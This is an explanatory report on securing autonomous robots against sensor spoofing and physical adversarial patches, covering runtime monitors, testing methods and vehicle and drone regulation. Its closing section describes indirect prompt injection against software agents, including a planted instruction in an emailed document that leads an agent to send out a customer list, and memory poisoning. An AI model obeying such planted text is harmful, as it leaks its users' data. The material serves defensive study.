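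Take a drone that must stay inside a boundary. A learned planner flies it, and the backup controller can do only one thing, which is to brake and hover. The monitor switches to the backup when

distance to boundary ≤ v × t + v² / (2a) + e

where v is the drone's speed towards the boundary, t is the time it takes to react, a is the braking it can always achieve, and e is the largest error expected in its position. At 12 metres per second, with half a second to react, braking of 4 m/s² and a 3-metre position error, the switch comes at 6 + 18 + 3 = 27 metres. At half that speed it comes at 10.5 metres, so the drone can still work near the edge if it flies slowly. The monitor returns control only once the drone is well clear, say 35 metres away. Otherwise the two controllers would keep taking over from each other.

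The drone stops before the boundary even if a bug, an adversarial patch or a misleading sign makes the planner steer across it. Engineers can fully verify a rule this short, which nobody can do for a learned planner. The drawbacks are that the drone has less space to fly in and sometimes stops needlessly.

The guarantee holds only if the numbers in the rule are accurate. The drone must be able to brake at 4 m/s² even with a full load, a weak battery and a tailwind. Bulusu notes that changing the payload alters how a drone responds and can make it unstable if its software doesn't adjust, so a backup tested without a parcel may not be safe with one.

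The position error e is the weak point. Suppose false satellite signals shift the drone's estimated position 40 metres away from the boundary, and the monitor uses the same estimate as the planner. When the monitor reads 27 metres to the boundary, the drone is already 13 metres outside. It needs another 24 metres to stop, so it ends up 37 metres outside even though every part of the system works as designed. A shift in the other direction makes the monitor halt a drone that is well inside, so an attacker can also use the safety system to stop a flight.

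Setting e to 40 metres would cover that attack but widen the strip to 64 metres on each side. In a field 200 metres across, the drone could fly at full speed only in the middle 72 metres. It would be better to give the monitor a position source that the attacker cannot reach with the same signal, such as a camera that recognises markers on the ground. Checks on the program itself do not help here because, as Bulusu observes, a monitor that confirms the software is executing its instructions in the proper order will not detect a spoofed sensor.

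Some limits on a robot's actions don't require an estimate of its surroundings. A tether holds a drone even if its receiver's readings are wrong, and a weak motor limits how hard an arm can push. Feng and colleagues recommend hardware safeguards like these alongside runtime assurance. They also want software to check every proposed action against physical constraints as well as its instructions. The contact switches on Amazon's earlier drone were a hardware safeguard of this kind because they did not depend on the lidar.

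### Flying on after an attack

After an alarm, a robot has to stay within the limits of its mission as well as avoid crashing. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) demonstrated this with an older recovery method on a simulated drone. During an attack on the drone's gyroscope, the method kept it in the air but let it sink to 15 metres, when its mission required at least 25. During an attack on its satellite position, the drone crossed its boundary.

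SpecGuard is a backup controller that also tries to keep the vehicle within the mission's limits. Other software first detects the attack and works out which sensor is giving false readings. SpecGuard then replaces those readings with an estimate based on the remaining sensors, trusted data from before the attack and a model of how the vehicle moves. A learned controller uses this estimate to fly the vehicle until the attack ends, then hands control back.

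The team trained the controller in simulation with a graded reward, based on how well it kept to 12 limits, including ones on height, speed and distance from obstacles. In flights without any attack, a controller trained on plain pass or fail broke a limit about 25% of the time, while one trained on the graded reward broke none. The latter had learned to turn away before it reached the limit.

In simulated missions with obvious attacks on one sensor, 92.1% of vehicles using SpecGuard got within five metres of their destination, compared with between 37.5% and 46% of those using five earlier methods. Attacks that aimed to break a limit succeeded 13.5% of the time with SpecGuard and at least 66.8% of the time with the others. Even when vehicles using SpecGuard missed their destination, they caused no collisions. Both parts of SpecGuard were necessary, because most of the attacks broke a limit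 when the estimate was used with the ordinary controller or the new controller was used without the estimate.

The evidence from real machines is more limited. A drone and a small ground vehicle each ran 20 missions, with recovery rates of 90% and 100%. The drone's true rate could be from about 70% to 97%. The researchers added false values to the readings in software, as is usual in this field, so the tests left out the complications of a real physical attack. They also did not count detector errors. A missed attack would not trigger recovery and might contaminate the stored data that recovery depends on.

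SpecGuard assumes that only one sensor is false at a time. When the team attacked the satellite receiver and the gyroscope together, the share of broken limits rose to 24%. Unlike the boundary monitor's backup, SpecGuard's controller is a learned model, so its safety rests on test results rather than a proof. A cautious designer could add the simple boundary rule on top of it.

Drones that fly in a group, unlike a lone delivery drone, can also use their distances from one another to check their positions. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) describes a group in which some drones have a trusted position reference and the rest measure their distance to the others. Under spoofing, the drones with a reference stayed within about 0.45 metres of their true position on average, and those without one stayed within 0.56 metres.

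### When the fallback is the danger

Dash and colleagues warn against assuming that an emergency landing is safe, because the drone may land somewhere hazardous or where the attacker can capture it. Every other fallback can also make matters worse in some conditions.

| Fallback | Reasonable when | Dangerous when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continue on trusted sensors | The software knows which sensor is false and has a substitute | It excludes the wrong sensor, or errors build up |
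| Slow down | The robot is a car in light traffic or a hovering drone | Traffic behind is fast, or a winged drone needs speed to stay up |
| Land | The ground below is clear and the height reading is sound | The drone is over a road, a crowd or water |
| Return to base | The position is trustworthy | The position is what the attacker falsified |
| Stop | A car is out of traffic, or an arm is holding nothing | A car is on a level crossing, or an arm has pinned someone |
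| Call a person | There is time and a working link | The link is jammed, or the operator sees the same false estimate |

A robot should not use one emergency mode for all alarms, because the right response depends on which input has failed. Returning to base is sensible for a drone that has lost its control link, but dangerous if its satellite position is false. If the drone detects signs of both problems, it should hold its height and use its camera to look for clear ground.

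### Whether to fix the model or plan for its failure

Researchers who work on sturdier perception argue, with good reason, that a simple monitor cannot prevent some harms. It can enforce a boundary using a map, but it cannot enforce a rule against hitting pedestrians unless the robot has detected them. If the camera misses someone and no other sensor detects them, the monitor treats the road as empty and allows the car to continue. Better perception also prevents ordinary accidents, which are much more common than attacks, and means robots have to stop in awkward places less often.

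Those who plan for defences to fail can cite past results. PercepGuard failed against attacks designed to evade it, and a certified model is safe only against the patch its developers specified. A limit on speed, height or force still applies during an attack that nobody anticipated. Feng and colleagues treat the ability to recover from an attack as a separate requirement from the ability to resist one, because a robot's actions are usually irreversible.

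Which defence to prioritise depends on the machine. Most of the harm a delivery drone or a robot arm can do depends on where it is, how fast it moves and how hard it pushes, so its designer should limit those first and improve the model afterwards. A robotaxi in a busy street is harder to make safe this way. Halving its speed cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, but a car slow enough to be harmless would be useless as a taxi. Its designer has to rely more on better perception, and above all on a second sensor that can trigger the brakes independently of the first.

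## Testing the whole machine rather than one model

Most of the success and detection rates given so far are for a single sensor or learned model, not the complete robot. Some of the clearest evidence about complete systems comes from ordinary cars that read traffic signs with a camera and display them to the driver.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide a sign from a detector. They drove four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from leading brands in the United States, past altered stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They had prepared the patterns on public detection models and had no access to the cars' software, so these were black-box attacks.

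One car reads both kinds of sign and the other three read only one kind each, so there were five functions to test. The team tested each function against six patterns and ran each of the 30 combinations three times. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it.

The patterns had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both involving the same car, the car missed the stop sign on every run. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly tested academic models. The published rates did not predict which attack would do best. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, while the one with the lowest, 18.9%, produced one of the two successes.

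With only three runs, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with a rate as high as 63%. The researchers reply that a car has many chances to detect the sign during each run, so they would not expect a few more runs to change the results.

### Cars that remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. To check, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still registered the sign every time. An ordinary object tracker drops a lost object within about three seconds, but these cars stored the sign until they had passed its position.

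To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A false sign has to work only once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and there are *n* independent moments, then

hiding succeeds overall = pⁿ

a false sign succeeds overall = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose there are ten independent moments. Hiding that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds at all ten only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A false sign that works just 10% of the time at each moment succeeds at least once 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

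Successive moments, like the video frames discussed earlier, are not independent, because the view hardly changes from one to the next. If each attack either succeeded at all ten moments or failed at all ten, hiding would work 90% of the time and the false sign 10%. Real results should usually fall between these figures and those for independent moments.

Success also varies with distance, and for attacks that hide an object, the range where they work worst matters most. In one white-box test, an attack hid a stop sign 87.1% of the time on average over the last 30 metres, but only 56.6% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that it would succeed against a car with memory 45.1% of the time. The attack appeared about three times as effective as a false sign from the same earlier paper when judged by the ordinary average, but the false sign did better, at 87.6%,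 when memory was taken into account.

The low test speed may also explain part of the cars' resistance. The team drove at 5 mph for safety, and at that speed a car takes about 13 seconds to cover 30 metres, compared with just over two at 30 mph. If the car has one independent chance per second to memorise the sign, and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding it each time, the attack would succeed on about 25% of slow approaches and 81% of fast ones.

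But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that showed no lasting memory also resisted every pattern, and the car that missed the stop sign had memory. The researchers call memory a potential major factor and leave open how else commercial detectors differ from academic ones.

A later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fits the prediction that false signs are easier. The team drove two commercial cars past patterns resembling street art or logos, ten times per scenario. In 97% of the runs, the cars displayed a speed limit or a children-crossing warning when no such sign was there. The attack was new, so memory alone does not explain the gap between 97% and 6.67%.

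### When the model fails but the car does not

Model-level success is how often an attack makes the model's output wrong, usually counted frame by frame, while system-level success is how often the attack makes the complete robot do something harmful. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, compared the two for stop-sign attacks. They measured how often four detectors missed altered signs outdoors, then gave a simulated car the same error rates. The strongest attack had a model-level success rate of 71.2%, but the car never ran the stop sign in ten trials at each of three ordinary speeds.

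The 71.2% also overstates the pattern's effect. It is an average over distances up to 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres that detector could not find an unaltered sign either. The published detection rates imply that, by the same measure, it missed the unaltered sign 66.4% of the time, so the pattern added only about five percentage points.

When the researchers redesigned the attacks to take account of the whole car, violations rose by around 70 percentage points, so the car's earlier clean record did not show that it was safe.

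Other parts of a robot can also override a model's output. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested three open-source driving programs in a simulator. Adversarial patches brought all three to a halt. Patches meant to steer the car off course caused errors in the models in two of the programs, but the cars stayed in their lanes because other software corrected the steering.

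Wong and colleagues then switched off the rules that compare the planned path with the GPS route. One car left its lane, while the other still followed the road, probably because of how its controller worked. Switching parts off shows a defender which part provides the protection, and so which updates require a new test. The researchers assumed that the GPS readings were genuine, so the result does not show how well the rules would work with false ones.

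### How to run a test

Testers should define the harmful outcome before they start. For a robotaxi, it might be crossing the stop line without stopping, and for a camera drone, coming within two metres of a person. They should count needless stops separately. In a simulation by Ma and colleagues, a new false-sign attack made the car stop in all ten runs, while three older ones never did. At least one of the older attacks took effect only at short range, which left the car too little time to respond.

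The test should then use the complete autonomy stack, including the trackers, monitors, fallbacks and full set of combined sensors that published studies mostly leave out. It should also run in closed loop. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving software, contrasts this with open-loop testing, in which the software processes recorded data and its decisions don't affect the data it receives next. When the patterned umbrella used by Xie and colleagues drew a drone closer, the pattern grew larger in the camera image and changed the drone's next movement, an effect that a fixed recording cannot reproduce.

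Tests need to cover varied conditions because an attack may work only in a narrow range of them. *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Hamon and Junklewitz, 2023) describes an attempt at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to reproduce a published sign attack. With the original set of simulated viewing changes, the attack succeeded 75% of the time, close to the published 78%. A different set reduced the success rate to 55%, and combining several stronger changes reduced it to between 7% and 18%. In the laboratory, slightly adjusting the camera could determine whether a printed pattern worked on a real stop sign.

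How well defences work also depends on conditions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed printed patches from many angles and found that defences did worst within 30 degrees of head-on. An average over all angles would not reveal this weakness, which matters because a robot often faces the object in its path.

A test should include both black-box attackers, who represent an outsider with a public model and a printer, and attackers with full knowledge, who represent the worst case. Each condition also needs comparison runs with the unaltered object and with an ordinary picture of the same size.

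Testers have to count independent trials rather than video frames, because a thousand frames from one approach to a sign are still only one trial. Ma and colleagues moved the car away after each run to clear its memory, since a sign remembered from one run could affect the next.

By the 3/n rule given earlier, showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed over two hours per car for 42 runs, so 300 would take more than 14 hours, and the daylight would change during that time. Most teams will therefore have to do most of their runs in simulation.

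### What simulators, tracks and roads can show

| Setting | What it can show | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded data | Whether the software's output changes | Whether the robot would get into danger |
| Simulation | Collisions, rare scenes and the effect of switching parts off, over many runs | Whether real light, sensors and brakes behave as simulated |
| Real computer or vehicle linked to a simulator | Timing faults and the behaviour of the actual hardware | How real sensors respond to the real scene |
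| Test track | The response of the complete machine to a physical attack | Dense traffic, rare scenes and low failure rates |
| Public road | False alarms and needless stops in ordinary service | Responses to attacks, which nobody can safely stage there |

Simulators can favour the attacker. In Wong and colleagues' simulator, daylight bleached the colours of the patches, so the team turned off the lighting effects on them. The patches that stopped the simulated cars might do worse on a sunlit road. Wang, Luo and colleagues used more realistic error rates, measured outdoors, but their simulation treated errors within each stretch of road as random from frame to frame, whereas real errors tend to come in runs.

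It is sensible to search for failures in simulation first, then repeat the worst ones on the vehicle's own computer, and then stage a sample of them on a track. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that supports testing with software alone, with real hardware and with a real vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) argues for closed-loop tests on real hardware, because attacks that often succeed against a model alone can fail against the full system.

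If the track results disagree with the simulation, the team should correct the simulator before relying on its other results. Road trials come last. The team runs them with the defence switched on and no attacks, to measure how often the defence interferes with normal driving.

### Retesting a defence against someone who knows it

Tests of a defence also have to include adaptive attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers, describes tests without them as "of very limited utility".

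*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) retested a defence that combines a model's internal readings of an image at several resolutions, with random noise added. The defence had appeared to keep 62% accuracy under attack on one standard set of small images and 48% on a harder set. Adaptive attacks reduced these to 11% and 14%. The noise had made harmful changes to an image difficult for standard attack software to find, but had not removed them.

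An earlier version of the retest had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the defence's stated limit. The figures above come from the corrected version. The experiment used digital images rather than a robot, but a robot's perception model can have the same weakness.

A usable defence must do more than resist adaptive attacks. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 patch defences and found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one, SAC, while another, PAD, largely resisted them. But PAD took about 30 seconds per image and tended to misidentify people as patches in physical tests.

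NutNet, which the researchers tested on pictures of pedestrians, performed best overall in that comparison. When Ma and colleagues applied it to traffic signs, their attack still succeeded 44% of the time and the detector found only 4% of genuine signs. A buyer should therefore ask for results on the robot's own task, with and without attacks.

Ideally, the people who run the adaptive test did not build the defence, and they have its full design and a stated amount of time to try to break it. If they fail, the buyer knows how much effort the defence withstood. A major change to the model, the defence or the planner calls for another test.

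### Is the threat overstated?

The low success rate on commercial cars partly supports the view that researchers have overstated the threat. Someone who put a published hiding pattern on a stop sign would probably fail against most of the cars tested. Hamon and Junklewitz conclude that such attacks are not easy on real roads without considerable money and expertise. They add that an attacker might get a similar effect by altering the sign at random.

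The opposing argument is that an attack with a low average success rate can still be dangerous, because one car missed the stop sign every time and cars of the same model with the same software probably share its weakness. Suppose that model makes up 1% of traffic at a junction that 10,000 cars pass each day. A pattern that always works on that model and never on any other car would have an average success rate of 1%, but it would hide the sign from 100 cars a day. It could affect every vehicle in a robotaxi fleet that runs one version of the software.

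Neither side can generalise far from tests of four cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands. The team tested one model from each of four brands and listed the fifth only to keep the manufacturers anonymous.

The average across cars helps estimate how often a copied pattern would work on an unknown car. A manufacturer needs the worst result for its own model, and can infer little about that from a low average across other cars. The average is also less reassuring for false signs, which worked far more often in the later tests.

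The harm depends on what the car does with the result. A driver can still see a stop sign that the dashboard fails to show, while a driverless robotaxi needs a map or another safeguard. The researchers reported the two successful patterns to the affected car's manufacturer. Makers of other models will have to run such tests to find out whether their cars have a similar weakness.

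## What standards and law require before release

UN Regulation 155, the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity, lists false satellite messages and some kinds of sensor tampering as risks, and leaves carmakers to identify others. It does not specifically require them to test their cars on altered stop signs. Safety standards for automated driving mostly do not cover deliberate attacks. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples but does not apply directly to cars or drones.

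### Vehicle cybersecurity

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires a manufacturer to hold a certificate for how it manages cybersecurity, valid for up to three years, and to get separate approval for each vehicle type. It applies in countries where an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, including all of the European Union, but not in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

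To get a vehicle approved, the maker must submit its risk assessment, the measures it took against each risk, and its tests with their results. The authority checks these documents and tests a sample vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks. After approval, the maker must report at least once a year on new attacks and on whether its measures still work.

An annex lists threats that every risk assessment must consider, and the authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer skipped any. Three of the threats involve deceptive inputs, but the measures the annex lists for these are poorly suited to them.

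| Listed threat | Listed measure | What the measure misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Genuine signals that someone rebroadcasts with a delay |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | False laser pulses, which need no remote access |
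| Manipulation of what a sensor collects, such as holding a magnet to a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | The magnet, which acts from outside the electronics |

The annex suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help against all three. But it describes this only as a measure that "could" work, and lists it under threats such as falsified mileage.

The regulation's list does not include patterns that mislead cameras or attacks on learned models, and the text can be read either to cover them or to leave them out. The maker must also assess "any other relevant risk" and find another measure where a listed one is insufficient, so an authority could ask for tests with altered signs. The maker could reply that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that a sticker on a sign threatens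 no component.

Even the entry on satellite messages drew an objection from the engineering body SAE International, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), a meeting record on a website that tracks vehicle rules. SAE's expert accepted that cryptographic authentication might be a good defense against spoofing, but did not want the example listed before the technology was in wide use. Galileo's authentication service became operational only in July 2025. A revision of the spoofing examples took effect in January 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155*, and the current list still includes satellite messages.

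The regulation also leaves a gap in the security of the control channel, because it requires carmakers to manage risks from their suppliers but not from customers such as robotaxi operators. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out in April 2026 that a vehicle could receive unauthorised requests from an operator whose own systems were under attack. It proposed that carmakers tell operators what minimum security their systems need.

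Engineers usually meet these requirements by following ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority, considers the standard a close match for the requirements. Under the standard, the maker rates the harm each attack could do and how feasible it is, then assembles a cybersecurity case, an argument backed by evidence. Makers can assess sensor attacks in the same way. The ratings depend on the quality of the data, however, and a low average success rate across car models can hide one that an attack always fools.

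### Safety standards that leave out the attacker

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to detect a pedestrian against low sun. The maker has to identify conditions that trigger such failures, test the known ones, search for unknown ones, and show that the remaining risk meets a limit it set in advance. The standard leaves cybersecurity threats to ISO/SAE 21434. It therefore covers ordinary graffiti on a stop sign but not stickers designed to mislead a model, even if the two look alike.

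ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, calls for a safety argument for AI components in road vehicles, with evidence on their training data, testing and monitoring after release. Its scope covers inadequate outputs, design errors and hardware faults but does not mention attackers. Results from adversarial tests could still strengthen the safety argument.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted a regulation for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) gives its number as UN Regulation 185 and reports that the co-chair of the group that drafted it told the forum that the regulation relies more on the maker's safety management, safety case and monitoring in service. A parallel text, which countries outside the approval system can also adopt, requires evidence from simulation, test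 tracks and real roads (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

A safety case can cover altered signs and false lidar returns more easily than a fixed list of tests can. But the maker writes the safety case, so whether it covers these attacks depends largely on whether the maker counts deliberate deception as a hazard.

### How a risk can belong to nobody

Suppose a carmaker has separate safety and security teams. The safety team excludes a misleading pattern on a road sign from its analysis because the pattern is an attack, and the security team excludes it because nobody has entered the car's network or changed its software. Each team has reasonably followed its own standard, but nobody has tested the car on the pattern.

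Feng and colleagues warn that separate assessments can miss such risks, which arise from interactions among software, sensors and motors. They credit recent standards work, notably ISO/IEC TR 5469 on functional safety and AI, with bringing the two fields closer. Regulation 155 takes a small step in the same direction by citing safety standards alongside the security standard in a footnote on the expertise that approval authorities need.

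Safety engineers weigh a hazard by how often it occurs naturally, so adding attacks to their list would not be enough. If dirt and wear produce a pattern the model misreads on one sign in 10 million, a fleet that passes a million signs a day would meet it about once every ten days. An attacker who copied the pattern onto a sign that the fleet passes 500 times a day could cause up to 500 errors a day, 5,000 times the natural rate. The safety team's analysis still shows which patterns are dangerous, but the security team then has to judge how hard it would be to put one in front of the car.

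The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration named these risks explicitly in its 2022 cybersecurity guidance, asking manufacturers to consider GPS spoofing, modified road signs, false lidar and radar signals, and inputs that trigger errors in learned models. The guidance is voluntary, and manufacturers do not have to submit evidence that they have followed it.

### How far the AI Act applies

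Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", a description that fits adversarial patches. Developers must document their testing and cybersecurity measures before the system goes on the market.

But under Article 2, most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply to cars and drones, because EU vehicle and aviation law already covers them. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules under those laws. Until such rules exist, a robotaxi maker does not have to provide any evidence under Article 15.

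The EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 made its high-risk requirements apply directly to machinery, including robot arms, if the AI is a safety component and the machine needs an outside assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those requirements, so makers of robot arms should check which date applies to their product.

### Drone rules on losing satellite navigation

Part 107, the basic American rules for small drones, requires checks of the surroundings and the control link before take-off, but no test of how the drone handles the loss of satellite navigation. The rules cover drones under 55 pounds that someone normally keeps in sight, so a large delivery drone needs further approvals. Part 108, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in August 2025, is also relevant to makers planning flights beyond the operator's sight.

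The FAA requires more when it certifies a design. Its criteria for the Matternet M2, a delivery drone it certified in 2022, required tests showing that a probable failure of GPS would not make the drone lose control or leave its permitted area. A separate requirement covered protection from "intentional unauthorized electronic interactions", a phrase that aviation standards commonly define to exclude physical attacks and electromagnetic jamming.

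The GPS test covers the effect of jamming but may miss spoofing. A drone could pass a test in which someone switches GPS off, yet follow a false position without raising an alarm.

European rules have a similar weakness. Operators of higher-risk flights usually carry out a standard risk assessment called SORA. They must show, at least through a design review, that no probable failure of the drone or of an outside system it relies on would take it beyond the planned airspace. Satellite navigation counts as an outside system, and "probable" means likely to happen at least once in the drone's working life. Near Kaliningrad, an operator could hardly argue that losing satellite signals is improbable. The rules are less clear on whether a false position also counts as a failure, so the operator should test for it.

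### California acts on behaviour

A regulator can sometimes act on a failure without deciding whether it was a safety or a security matter. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because of their behavior, without alleging an attack.

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen entries into closed work zones.

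The DMV's spokesman told KQED that the recurring incursions into places where people were working posed an "imminent hazard" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). Waymo replied that the recent incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) also reports that, by the company's figures, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles.

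Both positions can be right, because a fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still fail repeatedly in one kind of place. Bryan Reimer of MIT added that Waymo's software keeps changing, so its record from older miles may not reflect how its cars drive now.

Test mileage is also a weak guide to rare failures. Under rules that California approved in April 2026, makers of light vehicles must complete 50,000 miles in each phase of testing (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). By the 3/n rule, a company that drove those miles without entering a closure would have shown only that its vehicles do so less than about once in 17,000 miles. At that rate, they could still enter closures some 16,000 times over 270 million miles.

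To get the freeway permit back, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That condition would also cover a closure that a car missed because someone had tampered with the signs. But regulators who judge cars by their behaviour can act only after a failure. Waymo's cars met work zones often enough to reveal a pattern, whereas a weakness that only an attacker would trigger may leave no record until someone exploits it.

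### A release record for the delivery drone

An operator deciding whether to release new software for a delivery drone like Amazon's MK30 can avoid the gap between safety and security by recording accidents and attacks in one document. The document should begin with the exact versions of the software, learned models and sensors that the team tested, and the heaviest parcel it tested them with. Evidence from before a software update may no longer hold afterward, and the two Oregon crashes followed such an update.

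The main part of the record could look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining risk | Operating limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the operator can command the drone | The drone rejected unsigned, altered and replayed commands | A stolen key or a hacked ground station | No flight with signing off; a new key after any loss |
| A false satellite position cannot take it out of its area | Closed-loop tests with sudden and gradual errors, including by testers who knew the filter | The second position source fails in fog, in darkness or over featureless ground | No flight where that source is unavailable; a 27-metre margin at 12 metres per second |
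| The motors stop only on the ground | Tests with each height sensor giving false readings in turn | One cause misleads two sensors | No release of new height software without repeating the tests |
| It does not descend onto people | Trials with people, printed patterns and misleading text at the delivery point | Patterns that nobody has tried | Surveyed delivery points only; climb away if the sensors disagree |
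| It can land safely without its link or satellite signals | Flight tests of each loss alone and of both together | The clear ground is occupied | Routes that stay within reach of surveyed landing sites |

The 27-metre margin comes from the boundary rule worked out earlier, and holds only if the monitor's own position is accurate to 3 metres. The record should also state whether each piece of evidence came from simulation, a test site or ordinary flights. Broadcasting false satellite signals outdoors is generally illegal without permission, so the team may need a shielded room or an authorised event such as Jammertest.

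A claimed failure rate of "below 1%" needs to be stated per attack or per flight. Three hundred simulated attacks without a failure support that figure per attack. A per-flight rate also depends on how often attackers target delivery drones. Nobody has good data on that, so the record should list the frequency as unknown instead of using a guess to calculate a per-flight rate.

The operator should also list what it did not test, and why. For example, it might skip acoustic tests because demonstrated sound attacks on motion sensors work only within a few metres. But the MK30 drone drops its parcel from about 4 metres, so its operator would have to test for these attacks at the delivery point or explicitly accept the risk there.

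Finally, the record should name the person who accepted the remaining risks and list the events that would end the release. These might include a change to the perception model, a newly published attack on one of the sensors, or a flight in which two position sources disagreed without explanation. The operator should also decide in advance what evidence would justify flying again, because Waymo's cars went back into construction zones after its first round of fixes.

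## What carries over to software agents

A software agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser, an email account and a file store. It reads what the tools return, chooses the next step and acts through the same tools, for example by sending a message, editing a file or making a payment. Like an autonomous robot, it bases its actions on inputs that outsiders can influence.

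Suppose a company's agent is summarising a document that a supplier has emailed. The connection is encrypted and the supplier's signature verifies. But the document contains an instruction to send the company's customer list to an outside address, and the agent sends it. The supplier may have innocently passed on a file that someone else had edited. Authentication confirmed who sent the document, but not whether its contents were safe to act on.

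This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which someone places text in material an AI system reads and the system follows it as an instruction. The agent used its own valid account throughout. Lee (2026), a Korean lawyer, gives much the same example in *Was AI Used in the Record 8.4 Trillion Won Theft?* and concludes that a company has to check what an account is doing as well as who is using it.

### From a search assistant to working agents

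The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, according to David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In most early cases, users typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which an attacker, without using the chatbot, leaves text where the chatbot will probably retrieve it.

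Greshake and colleagues' targets included Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the web page a user had open. Instructions on the page changed the assistant's behaviour even when the user could not see them. The researchers compared reading retrieved text to running unknown code, and warned that an assistant with access to email could leak private data or forward the hostile text to other people.

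Agents now have that kind of access. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for these attacks. A month earlier, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. One method was to poison an agent's memory, the notes it keeps from one task to the next. Like a satellite receiver after spoofing, a poisoned agent can go wrong again long after the attack has ended, so its owner has to clear the memory as well as remove the hostile document.

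### Why the database remedy does not work

Security engineers have dealt with a similar-looking problem called SQL injection. Websites use a language called SQL to query their databases, and if a site pastes a visitor's input straight into a query, an attacker can type text that the database runs as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this attack, which is now rare, by keeping the input separate from the command so that the database never interprets it as one.

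David C, a technical director at the centre, argues that language models have no equivalent remedy. A model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. Nothing inside it separates instructions from data. A developer can mark the supplier's document as data, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but the marking is only more text in the model's input.

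In computer security, a "confused deputy" is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can normally fix such a program, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow. A company that could not tolerate that may have to do without the agent.

The argument resembles the earlier contrast between checking a message tag, which follows an exact rule, and recognising a pedestrian, which does not. It is a judgement about how current models work, not a proof. David C says only that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fully solve the problem. Developers could still make the errors much rarer.

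### How often current agents follow planted text

Developers publish test results for a new model in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did about as well as or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card.

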